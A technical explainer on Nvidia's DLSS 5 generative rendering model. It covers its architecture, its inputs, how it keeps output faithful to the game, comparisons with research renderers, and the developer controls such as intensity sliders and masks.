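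Working in a compressed latent space saves less time once the diffusion steps are fast, because the model still has to encode its inputs and decode its output, which a model that works directly on pixels doesn't need to do. The four-step version of AlayaRenderer ran the diffusion network 25 times less often than the fifty-step version, but produced frames only four times as fast, at 6.3 per second instead of 1.5. It spent most of the remaining time encoding the G-buffers and decoding the result. Lin and colleagues cut the time per frame from 159 milliseconds to 32 by replacing the encoder and decoder with much smaller ones.

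A compressed code also loses detail. This hardly matters for a text-to-image model, which has no original image to match. But DLSS 5 receives a finished frame with many details that should not change, such as the lettering on a jersey. Passing the frame through a lossy encoder could alter some of that lettering, even where the model made no other changes.

Fast movement causes further problems when several frames share one latent. Song and colleagues trained a pixel model and a latent model on the same videos to redraw a scene from its depth, the distance of each point from the camera. On the clips with the most movement, the pixel model kept 98 per cent of the original motion, while the latent model kept 83 per cent and blurred and deformed objects. The shared latent also delays the response to the player, because the model has to wait for the input for every frame in the group. In a separate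 test with a moving camera, generating single frames in pixels cut the median delay from 495 milliseconds to 34. Most of the longer delay came from the latent model generating twelve frames together.

The pixel model did worse on one common statistical measure of video quality, which compares generated videos with real ones. Over all the clips in the depth test, it scored 118 against 91, where lower is better.

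Working with pixels is also difficult, mainly because there are so many of them. Networks of this kind usually group pixels into square patches and process each patch as one unit, or token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 4K frame has 32,400 tokens. A transformer that compared every token with every other would process about a billion pairs in each layer. Doubling the width of the patches cuts the tokens to about a quarter and the pairs to about a sixteenth, but each token then has to represent 1,024 pixels instead of 256.

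Large patches can leave a visible grid where their edges do not match. Song and colleagues reduced their seam measure from 118.6 to 13.3 by letting the last part of the network process pixels across patch borders. They also found that the network should estimate the clean picture directly. When it estimated the velocity instead, it had to reproduce the random noise in every pixel, and its videos had 80 times as much noise. With these changes, they doubled the width and height of their videos without using more tokens per frame. Their quality score rose slightly, but the test shrinks each frame to at most 512 pixels before scoring, so it could not measure the added detail.

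### What Nvidia has and has not disclosed

Nvidia describes the model as a one-step diffusion model that works on pixels, both in the research overview and in the September launch article. It calls the network "compact" and says that the same input always gives the same output. The model therefore either starts without random noise or reuses a fixed noise pattern. Jon Peddie Research says the model is a transformer, which would fit with the networks in DLSS 4. Nvidia does not use the word in either account.

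Those two accounts leave out most of what another laboratory would need to build a copy, including the number of parameters, the patch size, the loss function and the training images. They also leave out whether the model learned from a slower teacher model. It may well have, since Nvidia presents large "foundational" generative models as the source of the realism and the computation needed to run them as the obstacle, and distillation is the usual way to reduce that computation. This is an inference from how other laboratories work. Any fuller description would be in the technical report linked from the overview, which Song and colleagues cite as *DLSS 5: Real-Time Generative Rendering*.

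Outsiders have started to reverse-engineer the released software. maanHimself rewrote the network in *OpenDLSS-NR* and describes the result as "bit-exact", meaning that its output matches the original's bit for bit. Such work can recover the network's layers and weights, but not the images or method used to train it. It may also describe an old version, because Nvidia has since released a faster model that needs less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Official DLSS 5 running on unsupported games delivers up to 90% better*.

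### One face in the neural pass

Nvidia's launch article compares images of the basketball player Cade Cunningham in *NBA 2K27* with DLSS 5 off and on. The game renders Cunningham from a scan of his face, lit by the lamps of a virtual arena. The DLSS 5 network then receives the frame, along with the motion vectors, information carried over from earlier frames and the developer's settings. It must infer from the picture which pixels are skin, hair or cloth and where the light comes from. The network runs once and returns a new colour for each pixel.

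The skin becomes warmer because the network imitates subsurface scattering, which softens and reddens the border between the lit and shaded sides of a cheek. TweakTown's *DLSS 5 was trained to 'preserve artistic intent'* also mentions visible pores and beads of sweat. Such comparisons do not show whether the pores were already in the artists' skin texture and became visible under better lighting, or whether the network added them.

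Ears change most when lit from behind, because the network makes them glow red. Nvidia's clearest example is a ramen chef in one of its demonstrations. The correct amount of red depends on the thickness of the ear and the strength of the lamp, and the network can only estimate both from the picture, since it doesn't trace light through the ear. If the lamp is outside the frame, the network also has to infer its position from its effect on other surfaces.

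Some light now passes between the strands of Cunningham's hair, which makes them easier to distinguish from one another and from the head. TweakTown noticed the same improvement in eyebrows and facial hair.

Shadows become darker and narrower where surfaces meet. Nvidia points to the line between Cunningham's neck and jersey collar. In its picture of another player, Tyrese Haliburton, it points to the shadows under the nose and chin and in the folds of a sleeve. The chef's headband now has a shadow along its edge, so it appears to press against the forehead. A ray tracer could have calculated many of these contact shadows from the existing scene, but the neural pass estimates them from how the frame looks, in the same run that handles the skin and hair.

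Nvidia chose all of these examples, and they show what it wants the model to do. Filling in what a frame lacks can also change things the artists had already decided. After the March demonstration, TweakTown's *DLSS 5 only takes 2D rendered frames and motion vectors as input* attributed altered character details to the model having to infer the materials.

The pass also cannot produce a physically accurate reflection from incomplete information, according to Jon Peddie Research. If a mirror should show someone standing behind the camera, but the game has not rendered that person, the network has no data on who is there, so any person it added would be invented.

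### Why there is no exact reference image

With enough time, a developer can render a perfect version of a frame for Super Resolution to imitate. For DLSS 5, the equivalent would be a photograph of the same scene. Cunningham is a real person, but nobody has a photograph of him that matches the game's pose and lighting pixel for pixel. The ramen chef is fictional, so there is no one to photograph.

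The original frame does not contain enough information to determine a single correct, realistic version of the chef. An artist who rebuilt the chef with film-quality skin and hair and rendered the frame for several hours would still have to decide how many grey hairs to add or how oily the skin should be. A second artist would decide differently, and both pictures could be completely realistic and fit the original frame equally well.

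Most published real-time systems avoid this difficulty because they imitate a game. Lin and colleagues recorded the action game *Black Myth: Wukong* and saved each finished frame with its G-buffers. Zhang and colleagues rendered the same scenes twice in Unreal Engine 5, once as plain coloured blocks and once in full detail, and collected 1,712 hours of matching video. In both datasets, the engine provides one correct output for each input. But a model trained this way can at best match the engine's picture, so it would also reproduce the plastic skin.

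Nvidia wanted DLSS 5 to go beyond what the game engine could render, so it needed another way to measure the network's errors. Methods that compare sets of images, like those used in distillation, can teach a network what real skin generally looks like without a matching photograph for each frame. On their own, these methods would let the network replace a character's face with any other realistic face, so Nvidia added training that keeps the output consistent with data from the renderer.

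Testing becomes harder for the same reason. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to generate the shooter *DOOM*. Its frames scored 29.4 decibels for pixel-by-pixel accuracy, about the same as a heavily compressed JPEG. The researchers could calculate this because the real game supplies the correct next frame. DLSS 5 has no correct frame to compare against, so a similar score would only measure how much it had changed the picture, and a network that did nothing would score perfectly. Testers can still measure flicker and speed and ask people which picture they prefer, but they cannot calculate how close a generated face is to the right one.

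### How fast other generative renderers are

Like DLSS 5, AlayaRenderer-Flash, from July 2026, lets the engine run the game and generates only the appearance. It produces 31.5 frames per second at 832 by 448 pixels on an H200, which is a data-centre chip rather than a gaming card. Matrix-Game 4.0 followed in October, a month after DLSS 5. Its engine draws a world of untextured blocks, and a video model turns them into a detailed scene.

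| System | The model starts from | Steps | Resolution | Frames per second | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlayaRenderer-Flash | G-buffers and a text prompt | 4 | 832 × 448 | 31.5 | H200 |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | Plain blocks and a text description | 1 | 864 × 480 | 83 | RTX 5090 |
| DLSS 5 in *NBA 2K27* | The game's finished frame | 1 | 3,840 × 2,160 | about 62, including the game | RTX 5090 |

The DLSS 5 figure is Jon Peddie Research's estimate of the render rate, based on Nvidia's advertised 370 frames per second, with five of every six frames inserted. In that test, the game rendered at 1080p and Super Resolution enlarged the result to 4K. DLSS 5 shares a gaming graphics card with the game, yet it processes about 11 times as many pixels per second as AlayaRenderer-Flash if the neural pass works on the 1080p frame, or about 44 times as many if it works on the 4K frame.

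The tasks are very different, though. AlayaRenderer-Flash calculates all the lighting from the G-buffers and lets the player type a new style for the whole world. DLSS 5 starts with a picture that already has lighting, and much of that picture should stay as it is, so a far smaller network may be enough. AlayaRenderer-Flash is also faster than the original fifty-step version but flickers more, according to Lin and colleagues' own measurements.

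The systems also differ in response time. AlayaRenderer-Flash generates four latent frames together, which with Wan's compression equal 16 frames of video, or half a second at its full speed. The model needs the G-buffers for the whole group before it can start, so it can show smooth motion and still react late to a player's steering. Zhang and colleagues use groups of four frames and measured 112 milliseconds from key press to display. DLSS 5 takes one frame and returns one frame, so it doesn't have to wait for later frames.

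### Was it the first?

Nvidia's research overview describes DLSS 5 as, to the best of the company's knowledge, "the first productized generative rendering model to operate in real time".

The claim would be wrong without the word "productized". Valevski and colleagues generated *DOOM* at 20 frames per second on a single Google AI chip in August 2024. AlayaRenderer-Flash was closer to DLSS 5 in design, and its developers showed it restyling the racing game *SuperTuxKart* in an interactive web demo. Their report came out six weeks before *NBA 2K27* got DLSS 5, but four months after Nvidia let journalists try it. Both were research projects, and neither was sold as part of a game.

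The hardest case for Nvidia is a game that *FrameDiffuser* (2025), a paper on generating frames from G-buffers, lists in its references as the first "fully AI-generated game", running at 20 frames per second. The description fits Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that Decart let the public play in a web browser in 2024. Oasis could reasonably be called a product, but it had no game engine underneath. Its network generated the world as well as the picture, and the landscape could change when the player looked away. Rendering normally means drawing a scene that something else keeps track of, and in that sense Oasis was not a rendering model.

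On that reading, Nvidia's claim holds up against all of these systems. Matrix-Game 4.0 came too late to affect that claim, but it shows how short Nvidia's lead was. Within weeks of the DLSS 5 release, Zhang and colleagues had a one-step generative renderer running on the same gaming card, though at a much lower resolution, and they released the code and trained model for free.

### Is DLSS 5 generative AI?

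On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, TweakTown wrote that DLSS 5 "isn't a generative AI model". It argued that DLSS 5 enhances a frame the game has already rendered, while generative tools create new images and videos. It also reported that Nvidia considers generative models unsuited to real-time graphics.

In its launch article, Nvidia describes "traditional generative models" as large, slow and too unpredictable for games. It introduces generative AI as the alternative to calculating every ray, and presents DLSS 5 as a new model that avoids the old drawbacks. The research overview has "Generative Neural Rendering" in its title, and the March press release had already quoted Huang on "blending handcrafted rendering with generative AI" (NVIDIA, 2026).

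TweakTown could have made a stronger argument for its side. A one-step model that always gives the same output for the same input is a function from one picture to another, and so is the network in Super Resolution. Someone looking only at the running software might see little difference between them. Diffusion alone doesn't distinguish DLSS 5 from an upscaler either, because *Causal Diffusion for Extreme Super-Resolution in Interactive Games* (2026) uses it to enlarge game frames by 8 to 16 times in each direction. Each rendered pixel then has to fill the space of 64 to 256. Old frames no longer contain enough samples at that scale, so the network has to make up the missing detail, although a correct high-resolution frame still exists for comparison.

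DLSS 5 is generative because it adds detail based on what its network learned about how real things look. The red in the ear, for example, comes from what the network learned about real ears. It isn't in the game's frame, and a better rendering of the same scene wouldn't show it unless the developer built a more realistic ear. DLSS 5 is still generative even though its output is predictable and it starts from a picture. A text-to-image program also produces the same image each time if it starts from the same noise, and many image generators can redraw a photograph that the user supplies.

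DLSS 5 is generative AI, but TweakTown was right that it does not make up a scene from a text prompt. Many players had feared something like that after March.

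## How DLSS 5 keeps its output tied to the game

Nvidia says ordinary image generators are too unpredictable for games because the same prompt can produce ten different pictures in ten tries. An artist can pick the best one, but a game character needs the same face in every frame. Even a generator that starts from the game's own frame can alter a face the artists designed, or add detail that flickers because it changes slightly each time. Nvidia tries to prevent this through the data it gives the network and the way it trained the network.

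### The rendered frame

DLSS 5's output stays tied to the game mainly because the game's frame already fixes each character's pose, face and clothes. *Programmable World Model* (2026), a paper on AI-generated worlds, describes a spectrum of generative renderers, from those given an explicit description of the scene, which tightly constrains the picture, to those given a rough one, which leaves more to the model. A finished frame is near the explicit end because it has the developers' colours and lighting as well as their shapes.

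The network can still paint over any pixel it receives. Nvidia has repeatedly said that DLSS 5 leaves a game's geometry unchanged. This is true because DLSS 5 runs after the engine has turned the triangles into a picture, but any filter applied at that stage would leave the geometry unchanged, however much it altered the image. PC Gamer's *I really thought Nvidia's DLSS 5 was going to be smarter* objected in March that unchanged geometry hardly matters if the model paints something else on top of it.

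### Motion vectors and memory

When the network adds pores to a cheek that moves between frames, it needs the motion vectors and some record of what it drew on the cheek before to keep the pores in place. If it placed them afresh in each frame, they would seem to crawl over the skin. Nvidia's research overview, *DLSS 5*, calls this record "carried temporal state". It could be the previous output picture, as in DLSS 2, or some of the network's internal numbers.

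Nvidia's overview is a better source on this point than Jon Peddie Research, which wrote that DLSS 5 processes each frame independently. If that were literally true, the network would have no record of the pores from earlier frames, and the motion vectors would have nothing to refer to. Peddie probably meant that the network finishes each frame without waiting for others.

Developers of video models often measure stability by following each point from one frame to the next:

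E = average of ‖yₜ(p) − yₜ₋₁(p − m)‖²

Here yₜ(p) is the output colour at pixel p in the current frame, yₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and m is the distance the content at p has moved. The average leaves out points hidden in the previous frame. Training can penalise a large E, and Nvidia says it trained the network for stability, though it does not give its method. E should not be zero, because a character who walks out of the shade should get brighter, and a network trained only to minimise E would delay that change.

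Memory also lets mistakes build up. If the network makes a cheek slightly too red and then uses that frame as its guide, the cheek may be redder still in the next one. *RGBX-Next* (2026) describes this problem in a network that works out base colour and other scene attributes from video. The network first trained on correct earlier frames, but in use it had to rely on its own, and its output became blurred after 100 to 200 frames, or about two or three seconds at 60 frames per second. Training it partly on its own output kept it steady for hundreds of frames.

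DLSS 5 gets a new frame from the engine each time, which helps keep its output tied to the game. Even so, in March TweakTown noticed ghosting in Nvidia's own footage and blamed the model's lack of access to the 3D scene. That may be the cause, but Super Resolution can also leave trails, and the footage alone does not show which one caused the ghosting.

### Training against the engine's own data

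During training, Nvidia used scene data from the engine to penalise output that no longer matched the scene. According to the launch article, this data included colour, albedo (base colour), detailed lighting and surface normals (the directions surfaces face).

Neither of Nvidia's accounts gives the formula. A simple version would be:

L = R(y) + λ₁‖b̂(y) − b‖² + λ₂‖n̂(y) − n‖²

R(y) is small when the output y looks like a real image. The engine supplies the true base colour b and surface direction n. A second network, like the one in *RGBX-Next*, estimates both from the output as b̂(y) and n̂(y). The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each mismatch between estimate and true value counts.

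If the output turns a blue jersey purple, the estimated base colour moves away from the engine's value and L rises. If the output only deepens the shadow in a fold, a good estimator attributes the darkening to the lighting, and L barely changes. Training therefore lets the network change the lighting on the jersey but discourages it from changing the base colour.

The weights are hard to choose. Very high weights make the original frame, with its plastic-looking skin, the safest output, while low weights let a realistic face score well even if it looks like someone else's. This kind of formula also measures changes by pixel count, but people care about some pixels far more than others. Slightly redder lips cover so little of the frame that they add almost nothing to L, but a player may think the character is wearing lipstick.

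In March, the YouTuber Daniel Owen sent Nvidia questions about the DLSS 5 demonstrations. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia clarifies DLSS 5 infers on 2D screencaps plus motion vectors* summarises the exchange. Grace, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*, seemed to be wearing make-up only when DLSS 5 was on, and a man in *Starfield* seemed to gain hair at his left temple. Nvidia's Jacob Freeman replied that the geometry was unchanged and that this was a very early preview. The released model may well be better, but the penalty applies only during training, and Nvidia describes no step that checks the finished picture against the engine's base colours while the game runs.

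### The same input gives the same output

Nvidia's claim that DLSS 5 always gives the same output for the same input has some outside support. maanHimself describes a rewritten version of the network as bit-exact, which would be impossible if the original drew new random numbers on every run.

Repeatable output makes faults much easier for a studio to find. If a tester reports a strange face, a programmer can replay the same frames and see the same face.

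However, "identical input" includes the motion vectors, the settings and the carried state, so a player who stops at the same spot twice after running in from different directions may see slightly different pictures. The guarantee also covers only one version of the model. In September, Nvidia expected to release model updates in the autumn, and a studio that had approved its characters under the old model would have to recheck them before adopting a new one.

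### Why it works on one frame at a time

Many video generators process a whole clip together. This helps keep the frames consistent, because the model can adjust each one to fit both earlier and later frames. In a game, the later frames do not exist yet because they depend on what the player does.

A model that needs N frames before it can start delays the first by (N − 1)/f seconds, where f is the frame rate. DiffusionRenderer, a video model that turns G-buffers into finished pictures, handles up to 24 frames at once. At 60 frames per second, the first of 24 frames would wait 383 milliseconds before the model began, and a player who moved the mouse would see no response during that time. Groups of four frames would cut the wait to 50 milliseconds. DLSS 5 processes one frame at a time, so it avoids this wait and delays the picture only by the time its network takes to run.

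DLSS 5 cannot revise a frame after displaying it. For example, if a pale figure in fog looks like a person, DLSS 5 may give it soft, warm skin. If the fog thins three frames later and the figure is clearly a marble statue, DLSS 5 has to change the skin to marble while the player is watching. A video model with the whole clip could have made the figure marble from the start.

### Does DLSS 5 read the G-buffer?

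Published accounts differ on what the network receives while a game runs. Nvidia's research overview lists the current frame, motion vectors, state carried between frames and the developer's artistic settings. It mentions scene attributes only in its description of training. Jon Peddie Research reported just before the release that the inputs can also include G-buffer data, such as base colour and metalness.

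On a matt surface, a pixel's brightness in the finished frame is roughly the surface's base brightness multiplied by the light reaching it. A wall pixel with a brightness of 0.18 could therefore be white paint (0.9) in dim light (0.2) or dark grey paint (0.2) in strong light (0.9). Without the G-buffer, the network has to infer which paint it is from the rest of the picture, and it might mistake a shadow that an artist painted onto the wall for a real one.

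If Peddie is right, DLSS 5 could follow a developer's materials much more closely, but only in games whose developers had connected the extra data. Its faithfulness could then vary from game to game, so results in *NBA 2K27* would be a poor guide to the next game. If Nvidia's list is complete, DLSS 5 has to guess at the materials in every game. It would also be easier to add, because a game with Super Resolution already supplies a frame and motion vectors.

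Nvidia's list of inputs is better supported than Peddie's. In March Freeman told Owen that "DLSS 5 takes a 2D frame plus motion vectors as input" and that "materials are inferred from the rendered frame". The September launch article lists the same two inputs. The research overview, the most technical of these sources, adds only the carried state and settings. Peddie gives no source for the longer list.

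Nvidia's wording may have caused the confusion. The launch article says the model uses the rendered frame "complete with its artist-designed geometry, textures, and lighting buffers", which sounds like a G-buffer. Elsewhere it says that the network interprets engine data "directly from the rendered frame" and that Nvidia trained it to recognise such data. A network that has learned to estimate base colour from a picture does not need it as a separate input. Tom's Hardware wrote in March that the inputs were "not limited to" colour and motion vectors, but the carried state and settings would account for that.

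Developers can exclude chosen objects from the effect without giving the network depth data. The engine can supply a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object, without giving the network any other scene data. PC Gamer had found this puzzling because excluding objects seemed to require some knowledge of depth.

### Research systems that read the G-buffer

Long before DLSS 5, *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021), by Richter and colleagues at Intel, described a network that made frames from *Grand Theft Auto V* look more like photographs. It had nearly the same purpose as DLSS 5 and also started from the game's finished frame, but it received the G-buffers along with that frame. Zhang and colleagues list both as examples of neural rendering.

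A second network compared the results with photographs taken from a car, mostly in German cities, and the first learned to make its images harder to tell from the photographs. Earlier methods had drawn trees in the sky, because the photographs often had trees at the top where the game had open sky. Richter and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing patches with similar content, and their results were more stable and realistic. But the network also turned the game's dry Californian hills green, like those in the German photographs. The G-buffer helped it identify the hills but did not make it keep them brown.

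*FrameDiffuser*, which Beisswenger, Dihlmann and Lensch published in December 2025, has a harder task because it never receives a finished frame after the first one. It generates all the lighting from nine numbers per pixel: three each for base colour and surface direction, and one each for depth, roughness and metalness. It builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, and also takes in its own previous frame. From that frame it estimates how much light each surface was getting:

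I = L(F) / (L(C) + ε)

F is the previous output, C is the previous base colour, L converts a colour to grey, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the wall pixel above, I is 0.2 if the paint is white and 0.9 if it is dark grey. The calculation separates paint from light, which a network with only the finished frame can only estimate, but it improved the picture only slightly because the G-buffer already provided most of the guidance.

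Training had three stages. The model first learned to draw from the G-buffer alone. Its developers then added the previous frame, with some noise to stop the model from relying on it too heavily. In the last stage, half of the previous frames were the model's own imperfect output. Without the noise and the last stage, the picture degraded severely within five frames, even though the model received a correct G-buffer for each one. Fresh data from the engine is therefore not enough to prevent drift, and DLSS 5 must also depend on how Nvidia trained it to use earlier frames.

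On unseen frames from its six training environments, *FrameDiffuser* scored 18.3 decibels for pixel accuracy, against 8.6 for X→RGB, a model that draws each frame separately. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 37 per cent of the full brightness range. The comparison favours *FrameDiffuser* because it had a separate model for each environment, while X→RGB is a general model. When the developers used a model trained on a sunny shopping street to render a grey city, the city gradually took on warmer light and stronger colours. The model still scored higher than X→RGB there, with 14.2 decibels against 7.5.

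The G-buffer gave artists good control over objects. When the developers added a barrel to it, the model drew a barrel with suitable shading and a shadow. Skies were a weak point because they have no surface for a G-buffer to record, so the developers had to paste the sky into the base colour. The system produced about one frame per second on an RTX 4090.

In a test of more than 3,000 frames, *FrameDiffuser* added light to rooms that should have been completely dark, because a G-buffer records a room's walls but not whether its lamp is on. DLSS 5 has the advantage here, since it starts from a frame where the engine has already left the room dark. Errors also built up near the end of the test, when the camera had almost stopped and the G-buffer hardly changed. A character standing still for a minute would therefore be a good test of DLSS 5 too.

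### When the frame lacks information

Freeman confirmed that DLSS 5 works only with what is on the screen. A lamp just behind the camera may be visible only as a bright patch on a wall. If the player turns around and the lamp comes into view, the network gets better information about the lighting. Its estimate of the lighting may then change, which could also change the colour of a nearby face. Reading the G-buffer would not help, because a G-buffer covers only visible surfaces.

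Ray tracing still matters with DLSS 5 because it adds lighting information to the frame. Notebookcheck had asked why anyone would still turn it on, having concluded that DLSS 5 does not understand ray tracing. If the engine has traced light from the hidden lamp to the wall and on to the face, the right colours are already in the frame when the network starts. Nvidia says ray-traced or path-traced frames give "dramatically more-accurate results", as one would expect, since the network has to infer whatever the frame leaves out.

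Surfaces that have just come into view cause a different problem. When a character steps out from behind a pillar, the previous frame doesn't show the character's face. TweakTown's *DLSS 4 research paper offers a detailed look* describes the same gap causing noise, because a denoiser has few earlier samples to work with.

DLSS 5 has an advantage because it starts from a finished frame that shows the face. But the network has no record of the detail it generated before the character went behind the pillar, so the pores and stray hairs may come back in slightly different places. Few players would notice that, but they might notice if the skin took several frames to settle.

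The result for a blurry texture depends on what the texture shows. Jon Peddie Research says a low-resolution texture remains one under DLSS 5. If a newspaper on a table is blurred, for example, no knowledge of real newspapers can recover the headline the artist wrote, so any sharp letters would be invented. Training against base colour should discourage this, because the engine's own record of the newspaper is just as blurred. Any plausible pores will do on a stranger's cheek, but a character's only scar, like the headline, has to match what the artist made.

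Stylized faces are difficult even when no information is missing from the frame. Characters in *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered* have exaggerated features, partly inherited from the 2006 original. Tom's Hardware was impressed that DLSS 5 added missing shadows under flowing hair, but said realistic skin on a cartoonish face could be "more off-putting than immersive". The network had kept the face's proportions, as Nvidia promised, and the new skin looked wrong because of them. Making the face more natural would have required redesigning the character.

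### Repeatable, stable and faithful

Nvidia's launch article promises results that are "deterministic, temporally stable and anchored to the game's content". A system can have the first two properties without the third. For example, a program that painted a red clown's nose on every character would be deterministic if the same frame always produced the same nose, and temporally stable if the nose stayed on the face as the character moved. It would not be anchored to the game's content, because the game's artists did not draw the nose.

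Repeatability doesn't guarantee stability. A network could return the same picture each time for the same frame, but a very different one after the camera moved slightly. Engineers can test for both properties without knowing what the artist wanted. They can check repeatability by running the same frames twice and comparing the files, and stability by following points across a moving scene and measuring how much they flicker.

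Stability can conflict with the artist's intent. A horror game may have a neon tube that is supposed to flicker, or film grain that should change in every frame. A network that smoothed out these changes would score better for stability but spoil the intended effect.

The issue with Grace's make-up was whether it was faithful to the game, and keeping it steady between frames would not have made it more acceptable. A steady error may be worse than a flickering one because it looks deliberate. PC Gamer also worried that a single model would make characters from different games resemble each other, which could happen even if every frame were repeatable and every face steady.

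Faithfulness is hard to test partly because it can mean two things. The output can be faithful to the frame the engine drew, and training against scene data measures part of that. It can also be faithful to the developers' "original artistic vision", which Nvidia says DLSS 5 lets them realise. That means the picture they would have made if they had not had to cut detail for speed, and no engine data records it. For *NBA 2K27*, the developer can compare a face with the real athlete's, but Grace is fictional, so someone at Capcom has to judge whether the result still looks like her.

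## What developers can adjust

If a studio thinks DLSS 5 has made a face look wrong, it can weaken the effect on that face, turn it off there or try another version of the model. Nvidia's launch article lists five controls for this: a choice of models, two intensity settings and two kinds of mask. Developers set them while making the game.

In March the list was different. According to 80 Level, Nvidia's FAQ said that artists could adjust blending, contrast, saturation and gamma (the brightness of the middle tones), and choose where the effect applied. Most of these are ordinary photo-editing adjustments. Blending mixes the two versions of each pixel:

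result = rendered + a × (generated − rendered)

The value a blends the game's own frame (a = 0) with the network's frame (a = 1). If the game renders a patch of cheek at a brightness of 0.50 and the network changes it to 0.60, setting a to 0.5 gives 0.55.

### The SIGGRAPH demonstration

Edward Liu, Nvidia's director of applied deep learning research, presented the newer controls in the company's keynote on 21 July 2026 at SIGGRAPH, the main annual conference on computer graphics. TechSpot (2026) describes two main sliders, three models labelled A, B and C, and a mask that finds characters automatically. In a still life, Nvidia also gave the bottles, the grapes and a pitcher their own settings.

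Liu compared several strengths of the same model. Club386's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent* (2026) found that the maximum looked unflatteringly like AI-generated video, so the highest setting is not necessarily the best. Club386 also noted that Nvidia had still not shown the technology during gameplay. The before-and-after pictures in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Hands Over Full Control To Artists* (2026) show a garden, a table of fruit and people in ornate rooms.

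According to TechSpot, Nvidia also said in the keynote that the model is a diffusion transformer, which the company distilled from much larger generative systems. Nvidia's two written accounts don't make this clear.

### Fine detail and broad light

The two sliders divide the network's changes by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across a picture. If a brick wall has a lamp at one end, the gradual darkening away from the lamp is low-frequency, while the thin lines of mortar are high-frequency because they switch between light and dark every few pixels. Blurring the picture removes the mortar lines but keeps the gradual darkening, so a program can get the low frequencies by blurring it and the high ones by subtracting the blurred version from the original.

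Structure Intensity controls the high-frequency changes. Nvidia's examples are ambient occlusion, reflections and subsurface scattering, and TechSpot adds contact shadows. Tone Intensity controls the low-frequency changes, meaning the broad lighting and colour of the scene. Nvidia says setting it to zero keeps the exact colours of the rendered frame.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels run down a player's neck, and the third is where the jersey collar touches the skin. The game has rendered all four at 0.50. The network brightens the skin and adds a contact shadow. If the average of the four stands for the broad light, the sliders would work like this:

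| Setting | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered frame | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both sliders full | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Structure full, Tone zero | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Structure zero, Tone full | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With Tone at zero, the neck keeps its original overall brightness and still gets its shadow. But every pixel has changed, so Nvidia's promise of exact colours can only be true of the broad colour, unless Structure is also at zero. Nvidia also puts subsurface scattering, the effect that turns ears red, under Structure, so a studio that sets Tone to zero to protect a character's complexion might still get redder ears.

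The table probably simplifies the real calculation. Nvidia's research overview, *DLSS 5*, lists the artistic settings among the network's inputs, so the network may have learned to respond to them itself. If so, a slider at half strength would not necessarily produce a picture halfway between the two extremes.

### Why there are several models

According to Liu, DLSS 5 offers three models because it has no correct picture to aim for, so somebody has to choose. Nvidia says the models have different weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and Club386 adds that their training data differed.

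A studio can use one model for a whole game or change models between scenes. Nvidia suggests using one model for dense foliage outdoors and another for dramatic interiors, or separate models for gameplay and cutscenes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off DLSS 5 with three AI modes* (2026), the switch happens in real time and adds no delay.

Tom's Hardware also reported that the models differ in how much they slow the game. Nvidia's launch article mentions only differences in the images they produce. Networks that differ only in their weights take the same time to run, so if Tom's Hardware is right, the models must also differ in size or design. The number of models is also uncertain. Modders found seven presets in a leaked file from *NBA 2K27*, and HotHardware could not tell how they related to the three Nvidia had shown (*NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s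 What To Expect*, 2026).

TechRadar's *Nvidia tries again to get gamers to accept DLSS 5* called the models "three different filters, essentially". That is a little harsh but fairly accurate for artists, who choose from finished models that Nvidia trained. In March, TweakTown noted that developers could not fine-tune the model to their own style by training it further on their own artwork, and Nvidia's launch article describes no way to do so.

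### Masks

A mask sets the strength of the effect separately for different parts of the frame. DLSS 5 has two kinds of mask, which differ in how they find an object.

The automatic mask, which Nvidia calls semantic, relies on the model to recognise objects in the picture. A developer can then strengthen the effect on the surroundings and reduce it on the characters, or the reverse. This takes little work, but the model might misidentify a shop-window mannequin or a face on a poster. HotHardware thought the feature seemed to work well but wanted to see it in a scene with more than one character, which Nvidia had not shown.

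An engine mask comes from the game itself, so it involves no guesswork. Nvidia suggests such masks for glassware, water droplets and foliage. Each masked object or group can have its own Structure and Tone settings. The studio has to decide which objects need a mask, which could be a lot of work in a large open world.

Masking can also create a mismatch. If the network deepens the shadows in a room but a mask excludes the person standing there, the person may look pasted in. A studio worried about a character's face may get a better result by weakening the effect there than by removing it.

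### Protecting the athletes in *NBA 2K27*

The main characters in *NBA 2K27* are real people whose faces basketball fans know well. In Nvidia's launch article, Peter Kavic, a senior producer at the game's developer, Visual Concepts, said the team set the overall tone and style to match the game's existing art direction. It then used a "per pixel uplift control mask" to fine-tune the detail on characters, because it wanted to "respect their likeness with the utmost care".

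Visual Concepts has not published its settings, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the mask for Cade Cunningham is 1 on his jersey and 0.4 on his face, and that it works like the blending formula above, with a separate value of a for each pixel. If the network darkens a fold in the jersey from 0.50 to 0.30, the full change appears in the final image. The same change to the crease beside his nose gives 0.50 + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.42. The crease is still darker than in the game's original image, but less likely to make him look much older.

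Because the mask has a value for every pixel, the team could also set it higher on the ears, where a red glow hardly affects the likeness, and lower around the eyes and mouth. The mask contains no information about what Cunningham looks like, and Nvidia describes no way to supply a reference photograph, so the team has to compare the result with the real player and change the mask when the likeness is poor.

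### Connecting DLSS 5 to a game

Studios add DLSS 5 through Streamline, Nvidia's open-source framework that gives a game engine a single connection point for DLSS and for upscalers from other chip companies. Nvidia provides a plugin for games made with Epic Games' Unreal Engine 5. Studios can use DLSS 5 with or without DLSS Super Resolution, Ray Reconstruction or Multi Frame Generation.

How much work it takes to add DLSS 5 seems to depend on the engine. Everstone Studio, which makes the martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet*, said in an interview published by Nvidia (2026) that it had kept its Streamline integration up to date and that adding DLSS 5 was a natural next step.

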